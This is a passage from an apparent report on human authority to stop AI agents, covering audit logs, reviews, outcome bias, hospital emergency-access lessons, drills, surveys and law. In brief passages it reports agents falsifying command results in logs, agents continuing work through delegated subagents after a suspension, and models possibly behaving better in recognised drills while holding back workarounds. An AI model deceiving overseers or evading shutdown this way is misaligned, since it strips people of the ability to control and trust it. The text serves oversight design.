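Software can fill in everything except the reason, which tends to be the weakest entry. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg found that checking for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and Norwegian hospital staff often gave reasons from a fixed list or ones that explained nothing. A short list is still right for an engineer in a hurry, but the company shouldn't rely on her choice. The saved query is better evidence because she doesn't have to write it. Muslim and Grégoire's design for health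 records applies the same idea by requiring an emergency request to include the patient readings that justify it.

He and Yu go further and tie each approval to a fingerprint of the evidence behind it, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data does. The record also names the version of the policy in force, so a reviewer can later rerun the decision under the rules that applied at the time. The reviewer can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the evidence since, but not that the evidence was true. If a faulty monitor reported 63 changes when there were six, the fingerprint would still match.

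Their broker writes one kind of signed record when it refuses a request and another when it attempts a change. The second kind includes the start, the end, the result and any error. A company should keep both kinds for its responders too. Otherwise a reviewer who finds an agent still running at 03:30 can't tell whether the engineer never tried to stop it or tried and failed.

A log of emergency access also omits the times when someone decided not to use it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a run, and such a log would not have recorded that advice. The company should therefore open a record whenever a trigger occurs. If the engineer lets the agent continue, she enters her name, the time and her reason, just as she would for a stop.

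### Alerts, names and storage

The alert to the security team and the managers has to be immediate, because a weekly summary could give a thief up to a week to use a stolen key unnoticed. The alert should also go to the engineer whose key was used, because only she would know at once that she hadn't used it. Hospitals have sent such notices quickly. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a trial at an American medical centre, where a monitoring system flagged 444 staff in seven months of 2018 for opening records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that same night.

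When someone uses a colleague's account, the log records the colleague as the user. This can happen even where the rules forbid it. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts that all had written procedures for personal sign-in, and found that staff at two of them had borrowed each other's user names and passwords.

A company that can't avoid a shared emergency account can keep a paper sheet in the safe to record who holds the account's key, which works even when the sign-in system is down. Whoever takes the key writes her name and the time, a witness signs, and she does the same when she returns it or hands it to a colleague. Reviewers can then attribute a command run at 03:20 to whoever held the key at that time. This works only if there is one key with one holder at a time, so the company has to change any password that goes with the key after each use.

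The engineer's role doesn't let her edit or delete logs, but an administrator's role might. He and Yu treat local administrators as untrusted, yet their security proof assumes that nobody can alter the ledger of decisions. A company has to make that assumption true. It can keep the log in a separate cloud account that another team runs, and give every other system a credential that can add entries but not change or remove them.

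It can also chain the entries together. If *e*ₙ is the latest entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and *H* the function that computes fingerprints, then:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every few minutes. An intruder could then rewrite only the last few minutes of entries without being detected.

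The chain protects only what reached the log, and an AI agent may corrupt the account of its actions before it is logged, as OpenAI's agents did with false command results. The reviewer should therefore take the list of actions from the database and payment system that received the commands.

The log store may be down during an incident. The engineer should still be able to suspend the agent, with her console saving the record locally until the store is working again. Powers that expose data or restore the agent's access can wait until then.

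### Four questions for the reviewer

A company might require someone to confirm, by the end of the next working day, that the use was genuine and that the extra powers have ended. A reviewer might then complete the full examination within a week, while people still remember the incident. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, reports that Norway's security code for the health sector requires hospitals to follow up every use of true emergency access as a deviation from normal practice.

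The reviewer shouldn't be the engineer, her manager, the restart approver or anyone on the agent's product team. An engineer from another shift can give him the technical help he needs. A company too small to have an independent reviewer can exchange reviews with another firm or pay an outsider.

By the time he starts, the company has learned that the agent did nothing wrong. A corporate customer had moved offices and emailed 63 new delivery addresses to a salesperson, who passed them to the agent. The salesperson never entered a customer request, so the changes looked unexplained. The stop delayed a morning's deliveries and cost about $50,000.

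**Was the trigger met on the information then available?** The reviewer looks at the saved query from 03:04, not the current database. It shows 63 changes and no matching requests, so the trigger was met. The salesperson's email doesn't count against the engineer because she had no access to it. A note about the move would count against her if her console had displayed one.

**Were the limits kept?** He compares the five commands with the delegation. Three are plainly within it. The refused one was an attempt to open a customer's record, which she says was a slip. The fifth revoked a token that the agent shared with a second agent, which prints invoices. Her authority covered only the first agent, so she had broken a limit, but she could not have known from the console that the token was shared.

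The reviewer checks that her authority ended when her role expired at 05:06. He tests that her old session can no longer suspend anything, because some applications let a session keep a role's permissions after the role expires. He also looks for anything she set up during the night that could outlast the role, such as a new token or a colleague's membership of a group.

The reviewer recommends that salespeople enter address changes as customer requests and that each agent have its own token. He gives each change an owner and a date. He recommends keeping the trigger at fifty, because one false alarm is weak evidence that the number is wrong.

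### A good decision with a bad result

The engineer made a sound decision that cost $50,000. Reviewers find this hard to accept, and psychologists have measured how hard.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which undergraduates judged other people's decisions. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both cases.

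Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, both the same in 46% and the failure higher in 9%. The true effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, none of whom rated both versions of a case. The results of decisions still influenced the ratings.

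The participants in the 1988 experiments were students reading short invented cases, not trained reviewers with a log in front of them, but one finding suggests that intending to ignore the outcome won't be enough. When Baron and Hershey asked, participants said that they shouldn't take outcomes into account, yet their judgments were still affected by them. Part of the reason may be that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating, and those arguments still stand out when people try to imagine not knowing the result. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the 63 addresses were correct will find it obvious that the engineer should have phoned someone in sales.

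A company can avoid this by splitting the review. A colleague prepares a file that stops at 03:07, and the reviewer answers the first question in writing before seeing anything later. If the whole office is talking about the incident, this won't work, and a reviewer from another site is better.

When a reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that she overlooked something. A good record of what she knew makes the outcome less relevant. Enough outcomes can also show how often a trigger is right. If 40 stops on the same trigger all turn out to be needless, the company should lower its estimate of the chance that the next alarm is real, but it can't conclude that any of those stops was a mistake.

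The bias also protects people who wrongly do nothing. In the earlier example, 8% of the monitor's alarms were real, and stopping the agent was worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm was real exceeded 2.4%. An engineer who ignores such an alarm makes the wrong decision, but 92 times out of 100 nothing bad happens. In those same 92 cases, an engineer who rightly stops the agent causes a needless outage. If the company judges by results, it will usually praise the first engineer and criticise the second. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A company should review some of the decisions to let an agent run, including those with no bad consequences.

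### Fear of blame, and approval of everything

Logging can deter people from doing their jobs. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys of people who use patient records. In one, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show they had opened it. In the other, 14.7% agreed at least somewhat that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. Both results are self-reported and concern reading a file rather than stopping a machine. An engineer who stops a service may have more to fear, since her colleagues will notice at once.

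The formula for the stopping threshold shows how blame distorts her choice. Let *c* be the blame she expects for a needless stop and *m* the blame for a missed incident. If she thinks only of herself, she stops the agent when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds:

*c* / (*c* + *m*)

If she expects equal blame for both mistakes, her threshold is 50%, and she ignores the 8% alarm that the company wants her to act on. Her threshold would fall to the company's 2.4% only if she expected 40 times as much blame for a missed incident as for a needless stop. Nobody can measure out blame that precisely, but in practice the company can get close by not penalising honest, needless stops.

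The company can put this promise in the written delegation, in more specific terms than the American nuclear regulators used. For instance, it can say that it won't discipline anyone who reasonably believed the trigger had occurred and truthfully reported what she did. The promise wouldn't cover someone who lied in the record, used the role to read a neighbour's file or switched off a competitor's agent for a friend. It would cover the shared token case, because she didn't know she was exceeding her limit.

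A company that worries too much about discouraging its staff can end up approving everything. The review then becomes a formality, and people learn that the limits don't matter. A reviewer who has closed 60 cases without recommending a change may not be reading them. The company can check by adding a few invented cases that contain a clear breach, such as an engineer deleting a log, and seeing whether he approves them.

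A review works better when fact-finding is separate from discipline. Engineers will speak more freely to a reviewer who doesn't decide their punishment, and he will find it easier to report a breach when doing so doesn't get a colleague fired. He can write "limit exceeded, no fault" about the shared token, which records the breach without accusing anyone. If he finds signs of deliberate misuse, he passes the case to a separate disciplinary process and takes no further part in it.

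### Hospital exceptions that became routine

Ferreira and colleagues feared that managers at their hospital in Porto would receive so many notices of emergency access that they would stop checking them, and the Norwegian evidence suggests that this fear was justified.

Røstad and Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They concluded that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Hystad gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral thesis, which apparently describe the same logs and cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. The system had a general exception, which staff could use whenever they needed a record that the normal rules closed to them, and an emergency exception for cases of real urgency. The general exception accounted for 17% of all accesses to records, while staff used the emergency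 exception only 67 times.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Hystad gives 54,096 uses of the general exception as 17% of accesses and 67 emergency uses as 0.07%. But if 67 is 0.07% of the total, the total is about 96,000, and 54,096 is more than half of it. Both counts make sense if they refer to patients whose records staff opened in this way. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite a Norwegian study, probably this one, in which about 45% of users had used an exception, on about half of some 100,000 patient records. On that reading, staff used the general exception for about one access in six, and those accesses covered most patients' records.

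Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons pointed to ordinary needs that the access rules should have met without an exception. As far as anyone could tell from such a log, widespread snooping wasn't the explanation. Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care, which is changeable and often unpredictable. The usual rules instead gave each person access according to role and department. A patient whose diagnosis changes three times may pass through three departments, and someone in each needs a record that the rules don't yet let them open.

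People stop thinking about an exception once they need it every day. Hystad reports from a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, that the general exception accounted for about 15% of all documents opened, and that a third of its heaviest users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 people interviewed who used it a lot, about half called it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

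The emergency exception stayed rare, though, at 67 uses a month, or about eight per hospital. One person could examine all eight properly in a day or two. It seems to have stayed rare because the general exception covered everyday needs. The general exception had become impossible to supervise, which is a serious drawback, but if a single exception had served both purposes, the 67 emergencies would have been hard to pick out from all the other uses.

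### Turning exceptions into ordinary permissions

Norwegian hospitals have tried to remove the everyday demand for emergency access by linking access to decisions about care. In an example from the national standard for patient records, a surgeon operates on a patient and decides that he should return for a check-up in a year. She enters that decision in the system, along with the information the check-up will require. When a different doctor sees the patient a year later, the earlier decision opens the record, so the doctor doesn't need an exception. In one widely used product, a referral, a planned appointment or a place on the operating list opens the record in the same way.

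A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* suggested that linking access to decisions would probably make auditing easier and save staff considerable time. But when Hystad surveyed record users and system managers at a hospital trust in 2014, asking them over several rounds to agree on the new method's main problems, they described many of the same problems as before. Staff still relied heavily on exceptions to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted. The survey collected opinions at one trust, so it can't show how much the number of exceptions fell, but it does show that they had not become rare.

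One improvement that came out of the survey was to make exceptions easier to use. This would save clinicians time but also tend to lengthen the logs that nobody follows up. Better rules would reduce both problems, so the reasons people give for using exceptions are worth reading even when a hospital can't check every access.

### What carries over to AI operations

Emergency stops of an AI system should be much rarer than staff opening a patient's record. A company with 20 stops a month can review all of them. It also doesn't face the hospital's problem of staff opening records out of curiosity and disclosures that can't be undone.

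The hospital experience applies more directly to permissions that widen access. Engineers who can't diagnose a fault without reading customer records will ask for that access every time, and will soon choose the same reason from the list without reading the list. The same could happen much faster with agents. If a company lets its agents ask a person for extra permission whenever a task requires it, 200 agents making five requests each a day would produce 1,000 requests. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take more than 33 hours of work a day, so the reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them.

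In the hospitals, frequent use of emergency access mostly showed that the rules were too strict for ordinary work. If engineers suspend an AI agent every night, however, either the trigger may be too sensitive or the agent may be faulty. The company has to find out which before it changes anything, because relaxing the trigger could leave a faulty agent running when it should be suspended.

### How many uses to examine

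When there are too many uses to examine them all, a company can review a random sample. If it reviews a share *s* of all uses and someone misuses the access *k* times, the chance that it examines at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

| Share reviewed | One misuse | Five misuses | Twenty misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

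If the company reviews a 10% sample of uses, someone who misuses access five times has only a 41% chance of having any of those misuses examined. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to review about 45% of all uses. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a misuse they examine. If they recognise half of those they see, the chance of catching at least one of the five with a 10% sample falls to 23%.

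Reviewing even a small sample can take a lot of work. Hystad reports that staff at Rikshospitalet opened records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those were exceptions and each took two minutes to check, a full review would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 31 people working full time. Reviewing a 10% sample would still take about three people.

Software can choose the cases to review instead. Researchers at Oslo University Hospital drew up 17 patterns that might indicate snooping and tested eight. Their program scored about 7.3 million record openings and flagged 150, of which department heads pursued 29. A person could read 150 cases in a day or two. The researchers concluded that spot checks alone weren't enough for real control. But not all 29 cases were proven misuse, and the figures don't measure how much snooping the program missed. In tests on simulated logs,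 precision, the share of flagged cases that were malicious, varied widely. Yeng and colleagues report a best precision of 65.5% in one comparison and 99.8% in another.

Risk scores work best when combined with a random sample. Suppose a program flags 60% of misuses for full review, and the company reviews a random 10% of everything else. The chance of examining any one misuse is then 64% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), and with five independent misuses the chance of examining at least one is 99.4%. Someone who knows what the program looks for can avoid being flagged, which lowers the second figure to 41%, or to zero if there is no random sample.

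Two other methods don't depend on finding the right case. A usage limit lets each person use the access a set number of times before a reviewer must check how they used it. An authority that needs ratification lapses unless someone confirms it by a deadline.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every use | Emergency stops and other rare, powerful actions | Becomes a formality when the numbers grow |
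| Risk scores with a random sample | Thousands of requests to read data or widen permissions | Misses misuse that looks normal |
| Usage limit | Repeated access to sensitive records | Can block someone in a real emergency |
| Lapse unless ratified | Broad or unlisted powers | A busy reviewer can remove a power that people need |

A limit of three unreviewed uses would guarantee a review for someone who misuses access five times, whereas reviewing a 10% sample gives only a 41% chance of one. The limit would not catch someone who stops at three. When the access is used to suspend an agent, the limit should never block the fourth use, since the fourth fault may be the worst. Instead, the fourth use can trigger an alert to a manager and bring the review forward to the same morning.

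If nobody ratifies a use by the deadline, only the responder's power should lapse, since a stopped agent stays off until someone approves its restart. The basic power to suspend should be an exception, because losing it over a late review would leave the company without night cover. For that power, the deadline should put pressure on the reviewer instead, for instance by having overdue cases reported to the reviewer's manager after a week.

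Ratification fits the incident commander's authority to take reasonable actions that aren't listed in advance. Suppose she disconnects an office network to contain an agent. Her authority to take further unlisted steps could lapse after 12 hours unless the head of operations confirms it in writing. Even if it lapsed, the network would stay disconnected until someone had checked that it was safe to reconnect. The head of operations should have to give a reason for confirming, because one-click confirmation soon becomes automatic, as choosing a reason from a hospital's list does.

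### Changing the delegation afterwards

Reviewing a single use mostly leads to repairs, such as giving each agent a separate token. Changes to the delegation itself should be based on a pattern across several uses. To find such patterns, the company can group all the uses by the need behind them every six months. For example, it might find that its engineers suspended the customer-records agent 24 times, 18 of them on Sunday nights, when another department imports a large file and the agent misreads half-finished entries. The engineers were right to act each time, but the Sunday fault is too regular to keep treating as an emergency.

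It is better for the company to schedule an automatic pause for the length of the Sunday import, with an ordinary owner and ordinary approval, than to give the engineers permanent, broader power over the agent. Broader power would also solve the Sunday problem, but the engineers don't need it on the other six nights. With the scheduled pause, emergency suspensions fall from 24 to about six in half a year, few enough to review each one carefully, and the emergency role doesn't grow.

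The same approach works for access to data. If engineers keep asking to read customer records during a fault, and their reasons show that they only need to know which fields the agent changed, the company can add a view that lists those fields without their contents. It should then stop accepting that reason for emergency access, or engineers will keep using emergency access out of habit.

Some incidents justify more emergency authority. After the shared-token incident, for example, the company might let the engineer suspend two agents when they use the same credentials. The reviewer can propose this, but the person who issued the delegation should decide, so that reviewers can't expand the powers they review. The change should specify what triggers the extra authority and when it ends, perhaps after 90 days. The authority then expires automatically. If the company still hasn't separated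 the tokens, whoever wants to keep the authority has to request it again and explain why the repair is late.

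## Drills and measured readiness

With only six real suspensions in half a year, the company can't learn much about whether the engineer's phone will wake her, whether her key still works or whether the agent will stop. It can find out sooner by running timed drills.

### Where the time goes

A stop has five stages: detecting the harm, reaching a responder, deciding, carrying out the stop and confirming that it worked. Suppose the customer-records agent makes its first wrong change at 02:00, and the company's switch is as fast as OpenAI's Control Room.

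| Stage | Ends at | Time taken | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 02:18:00 | 18 min | The monitor, which checks the database every 20 minutes, raises an alert |
| Reaching a responder | 02:25:00 | 7 min | The first page doesn't wake the engineer, but the second does, and she signs in |
| Decision | 02:43:00 | 18 min | She compares the changes with customer requests and orders a stop |
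| Execution | 02:43:35 | 35 sec | The agent loses its access |
| Confirmation | 02:50:00 | 6 min 25 sec | She tries an old token and watches the log until after the scheduler's next start |

The agent changes one record every two seconds, so it has altered about 1,300 by the time it stops. The switch takes just over 1% of the 50 minutes, and making it instantaneous would spare only 17 records. If the monitor checked every five minutes, the alert would come at least 11 minutes earlier and spare about 330 records. Cutting the agent's access by default ten minutes after the alert, unless someone had recorded a decision, would spare 450.

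The company should time each stage separately. The engineer's 18-minute investigation is within the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff, so checking only that limit would reveal no problem. The whole response can be slow even if each stage usually goes well. If each of the five stages independently meets its target 90% of the time, all five meet their targets only 59% of the time.

### Discussion exercises, credential tests and live stops

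In a discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, people explain how they would respond to an invented incident. It mainly tests the decision stage. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first such exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts spent four hours working out how government and companies would share information and respond together.

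The research organisation RAND examined how prepared governments and developers were for a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

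RAND later ran exercises without such thresholds in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. With no agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The exercises show that experienced people don't settle such questions quickly when nobody has answered them beforehand, though three sessions with policymakers can't show how long a real government would take.

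A company can check for the same problem by giving its on-call staff an account of OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026. Before any discussion, each person writes down whether to stop the run and who has the right to decide, so that junior staff don't simply agree with the most senior person. If the answers differ, the delegation isn't clear enough.

The company needs a paging test and a credential test, because a discussion can't reveal that the engineer's phone is on silent or that her key has expired. It should run both more often than the 90-day check that Microsoft recommends for emergency accounts. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, and when the company last replaced all its credentials in practice rather than on paper. It also suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find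 out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. A responder who needs an hour to do that in a drill probably won't be able to revoke all of an agent's access within minutes.

Even a working key doesn't prove that the agent will stop. In a live stop, staff suspend a real agent in normal operation and watch what else breaks. The test might reveal that two agents share a token before an engineer disables the wrong one at night. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, argues in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. In the same article, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the US bank deposit insurer, warns that pulling an agent out of payments or fraud screening without a fallback is itself an incident.

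Both are right, and a company can satisfy both by starting the fallback first, stopping one copy of the agent at a quiet hour, and extending the test only if that goes well. To measure all five stages, the company also has to stage a harmless fault without warning the engineer, because a drill she expects is poor evidence of how well the company detects faults or how quickly anyone can reach her.

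A few successful drills are weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If it failed half the time, a company would still have a 6% chance of passing four drills in a row. Even twelve drills without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 20%. Live stops are too disruptive to run every week, but the company can test paging and credentials that often and so gather much more evidence about those stages.

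### The stand-down drill

A group of agents can keep working even when all these tests succeed. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a stand-down drill to test for this. An organisation tells agents that are working together to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The article argues that no organisation should give agents access to its systems until it is sure they will obey such an order.

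The two checks can give different results. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey by the identity security company Delinea, notes that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need longer to end its session, so the agent may keep working in the meantime. Conversely, an idle agent with a valid key can start again whenever something prompts it. In the survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when its session ended.

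An agent can also delegate work to another agent, so a suspension test of the first agent alone can pass while the work continues. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a military logistics system after finding bad data. The main screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated work, keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

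The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. If each agent obeys a stop command 99.9% of the time, and 1,200 agents (roughly the number on the message board in the Hugging Face incident) respond independently, the chance that all of them stop is only 30% (0.999¹²⁰⁰). Agents that work together may not respond independently. One may pass on its token or restart another, and neither can happen when engineers test a single agent in an empty sandbox. In Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), 97% of surveyed technology leaders said they ran agents that call other agents, so few companies can ignore this problem.

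The company in the example could run the drill like this:

1. Set up 20 agents on a copy of the customer database, with the same tools, task queue and message channels as in normal work.
2. Give them a long task and order them all to stop when it is half finished, so that they have a reason to carry on.
3. Try every token they held, including any they passed to one another or to subagents.
4. Watch the database's own log until after the scheduler's next start. Any new change is a failure.
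5. Repeat the drill, but cut the agents' access without telling them to stop.

The last step is there because a stop must not depend on the agents' obedience, which the published proposal largely takes for granted.

Somani and colleagues note that models may operate differently in test environments. Agents that recognise a drill might behave better than they would in a real incident. Making the drill resemble ordinary work helps, though nobody can be certain that the drill has fooled a capable model. The forced stop is less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation, but agents could still hold back a workaround during the drill and use it in a real incident.

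Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Some drills should therefore start with an agent that already has an administrator account or a copy on another machine, so that responders also practise the broader stops. Engineers need to isolate these drills from live systems. The American agencies' guidance, as The Vanguard USA reports it, similarly allows the use of AI to attack an organisation's own controls only where actions outside the permitted scope couldn't harm critical systems.

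### What the surveys asked

Most published figures on readiness come from asking people rather than timing them. ISACA, a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, asked professionals how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of 681 European professionals who answered in February 2026, 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour (ISACA, 2026). In the worldwide poll of more than 3,400 people, 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer (ISACA, 2026). ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), released with the full poll in May, added that 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

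ISACA's poll suggests that knowledge of the stopping procedure hasn't spread through organisations. It doesn't support ISACA's suggestion that most European organisations might leave a faulty system running for more than half an hour, because an auditor or privacy specialist may not know what the operations team can do. Of the respondents worldwide who estimated how long stopping a system would take, about 82% said an hour or less, though they may be too optimistic. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need them.

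Retellings have distorted the banking survey more. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Given four options, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, about 72% in total. These answers rank areas within each bank and don't measure how prepared the bank is in any of them. Someone whose bank has a well-tested kill switch could still choose it as the weakest of four strong areas, and someone whose bank has no switch could choose reporting because that is even worse. If the answers had been spread evenly, any two areas would have totalled 50%.

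American Banker nevertheless reported in its headline that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting. The sponsor, Wolters Kluwer (2026), made a similar mistake in its press release, writing that 34.35% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", although that was not what they had been asked. Duffus and May describe the result accurately in their later article.

Companies that sell tools for controlling agents have asked about speed more directly. The research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 900 senior technology leaders for Gravitee in October 2026, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom. The identity company Okta published its own figures in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* covers a survey by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates. *Survey finds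 AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives that survey's sample as 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The Cloud Security Alliance ran another survey, which the agent security company Zenity commissioned.

| Survey | What the answer covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Revoking a rogue agent's access | 6% can do it within an hour |
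| Okta | Revoking a rogue agent's access | 26% do it within minutes |
| SecureWorld, on Cequence | Detecting and containing an action outside the agent's scope | 32% can do it automatically within minutes |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Detection and response | 58% need five hours or more |

Gravitee's and Okta's results are hard to reconcile. The share of Okta's respondents who claim to revoke access within minutes is more than four times the share of Gravitee's who claim to do so within an hour. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since random sampling error on Gravitee's 6% is only about 1.6 percentage points either way. Gravitee and Okta may have worded the question differently or surveyed companies with very different systems. Some respondents may have been thinking of revoking a single password, and others of cutting off every system the agent can enter. Gravitee's figure is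 therefore weak evidence of how many companies could stop an agent in time, especially as Gravitee sells a product to those that couldn't. The other two surveys' figures also cover detection, so they aren't comparable with Gravitee's or Okta's.

### Missing stopping times

None of these surveys measures how long people took to stop an AI system in a real incident. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during an incident, but the announcement doesn't include how long that took. Those times would have been more useful than the respondents' estimates.

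Response times are public for a few incidents. OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs after the alert of 19 July 2026, and about two and a half hours in September to stop a run whose alert someone was already reviewing. The UK's AI Security Institute ended its evaluation runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to Eurasia Review, though that hour doesn't include the time before detection.

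These cases all come from organisations that test advanced models and have specialist staff, so they reveal little about a retailer whose refund agent fails at night. They are also too few to average. In their guidance, the American agencies ask operators to voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with the government. If those reports included when the first harmful act happened and when each of the five stages ended, companies could compare their drills with real incidents.

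## Legal duties and shutdown orders from governments

The American agencies ask companies to share incident details voluntarily, but some laws require reports. A company may have to report an incident but have no legal duty to maintain a way to stop its system, and the government that receives the report may have no power to order the company to stop it.

### The law in force

| Law | Whom it binds | Must they be able to stop the system? | Must they report incidents? | May a government order a stop? |
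|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and the organisations that use the systems | Yes | Yes, usually within 15 days | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | No explicit duty | Yes, if the model poses systemic risk | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took the most computing power to train | No | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
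| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | No | Yes, within 72 hours | No |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some systems in medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. For an agent that sorts a hospital's scans, a safe halt would mean returning the scans to order of arrival, because an empty screen would leave the radiologists without a queue.

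Article 26 comes closest to requiring a decision right. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The organisation can choose who gives the order, and the article doesn't require different people to stop and restart the system. Providers have a similar duty under Article 20 to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

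An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The European Commission's power over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents, has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It may first open a dialogue with the provider, so the article suits a persistent danger better than an attack that an agent is already carrying out.

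SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their internal governance and how they respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to name the role that may stop a model. The night engineer's company probably has no duties under any of these laws, because it rents its model and its agent only maintains customer records. Privacy or banking law may impose other duties. The company needs a written delegation for its own protection rather than to satisfy a regulator.

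### Voluntary guidance

American guidance gives more attention to who decides. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for organisations to have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use. Responsibilities for doing so should be "assigned and understood", so the framework covers the authority to decide as well as the technical means.

The guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 is more detailed. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence" because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The guide isn't limited to machines more intelligent than people.

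NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Such a policy is close to a list of pre-authorised actions with triggers. The agencies also recommend criteria for near-misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The unapproved messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 would have counted as at least a near-miss, so a company following the agencies' guide would have had to decide how serious they were.

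The agencies favour automating the stop but give people a larger part in the restart. According to National Law Review's summary of the guide, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. To restart, they should replay the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it, and document the decision and the remaining risk. The Vanguard USA reports that work should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The company's own delegation similarly allows a quick stop but requires a senior person for a restart.

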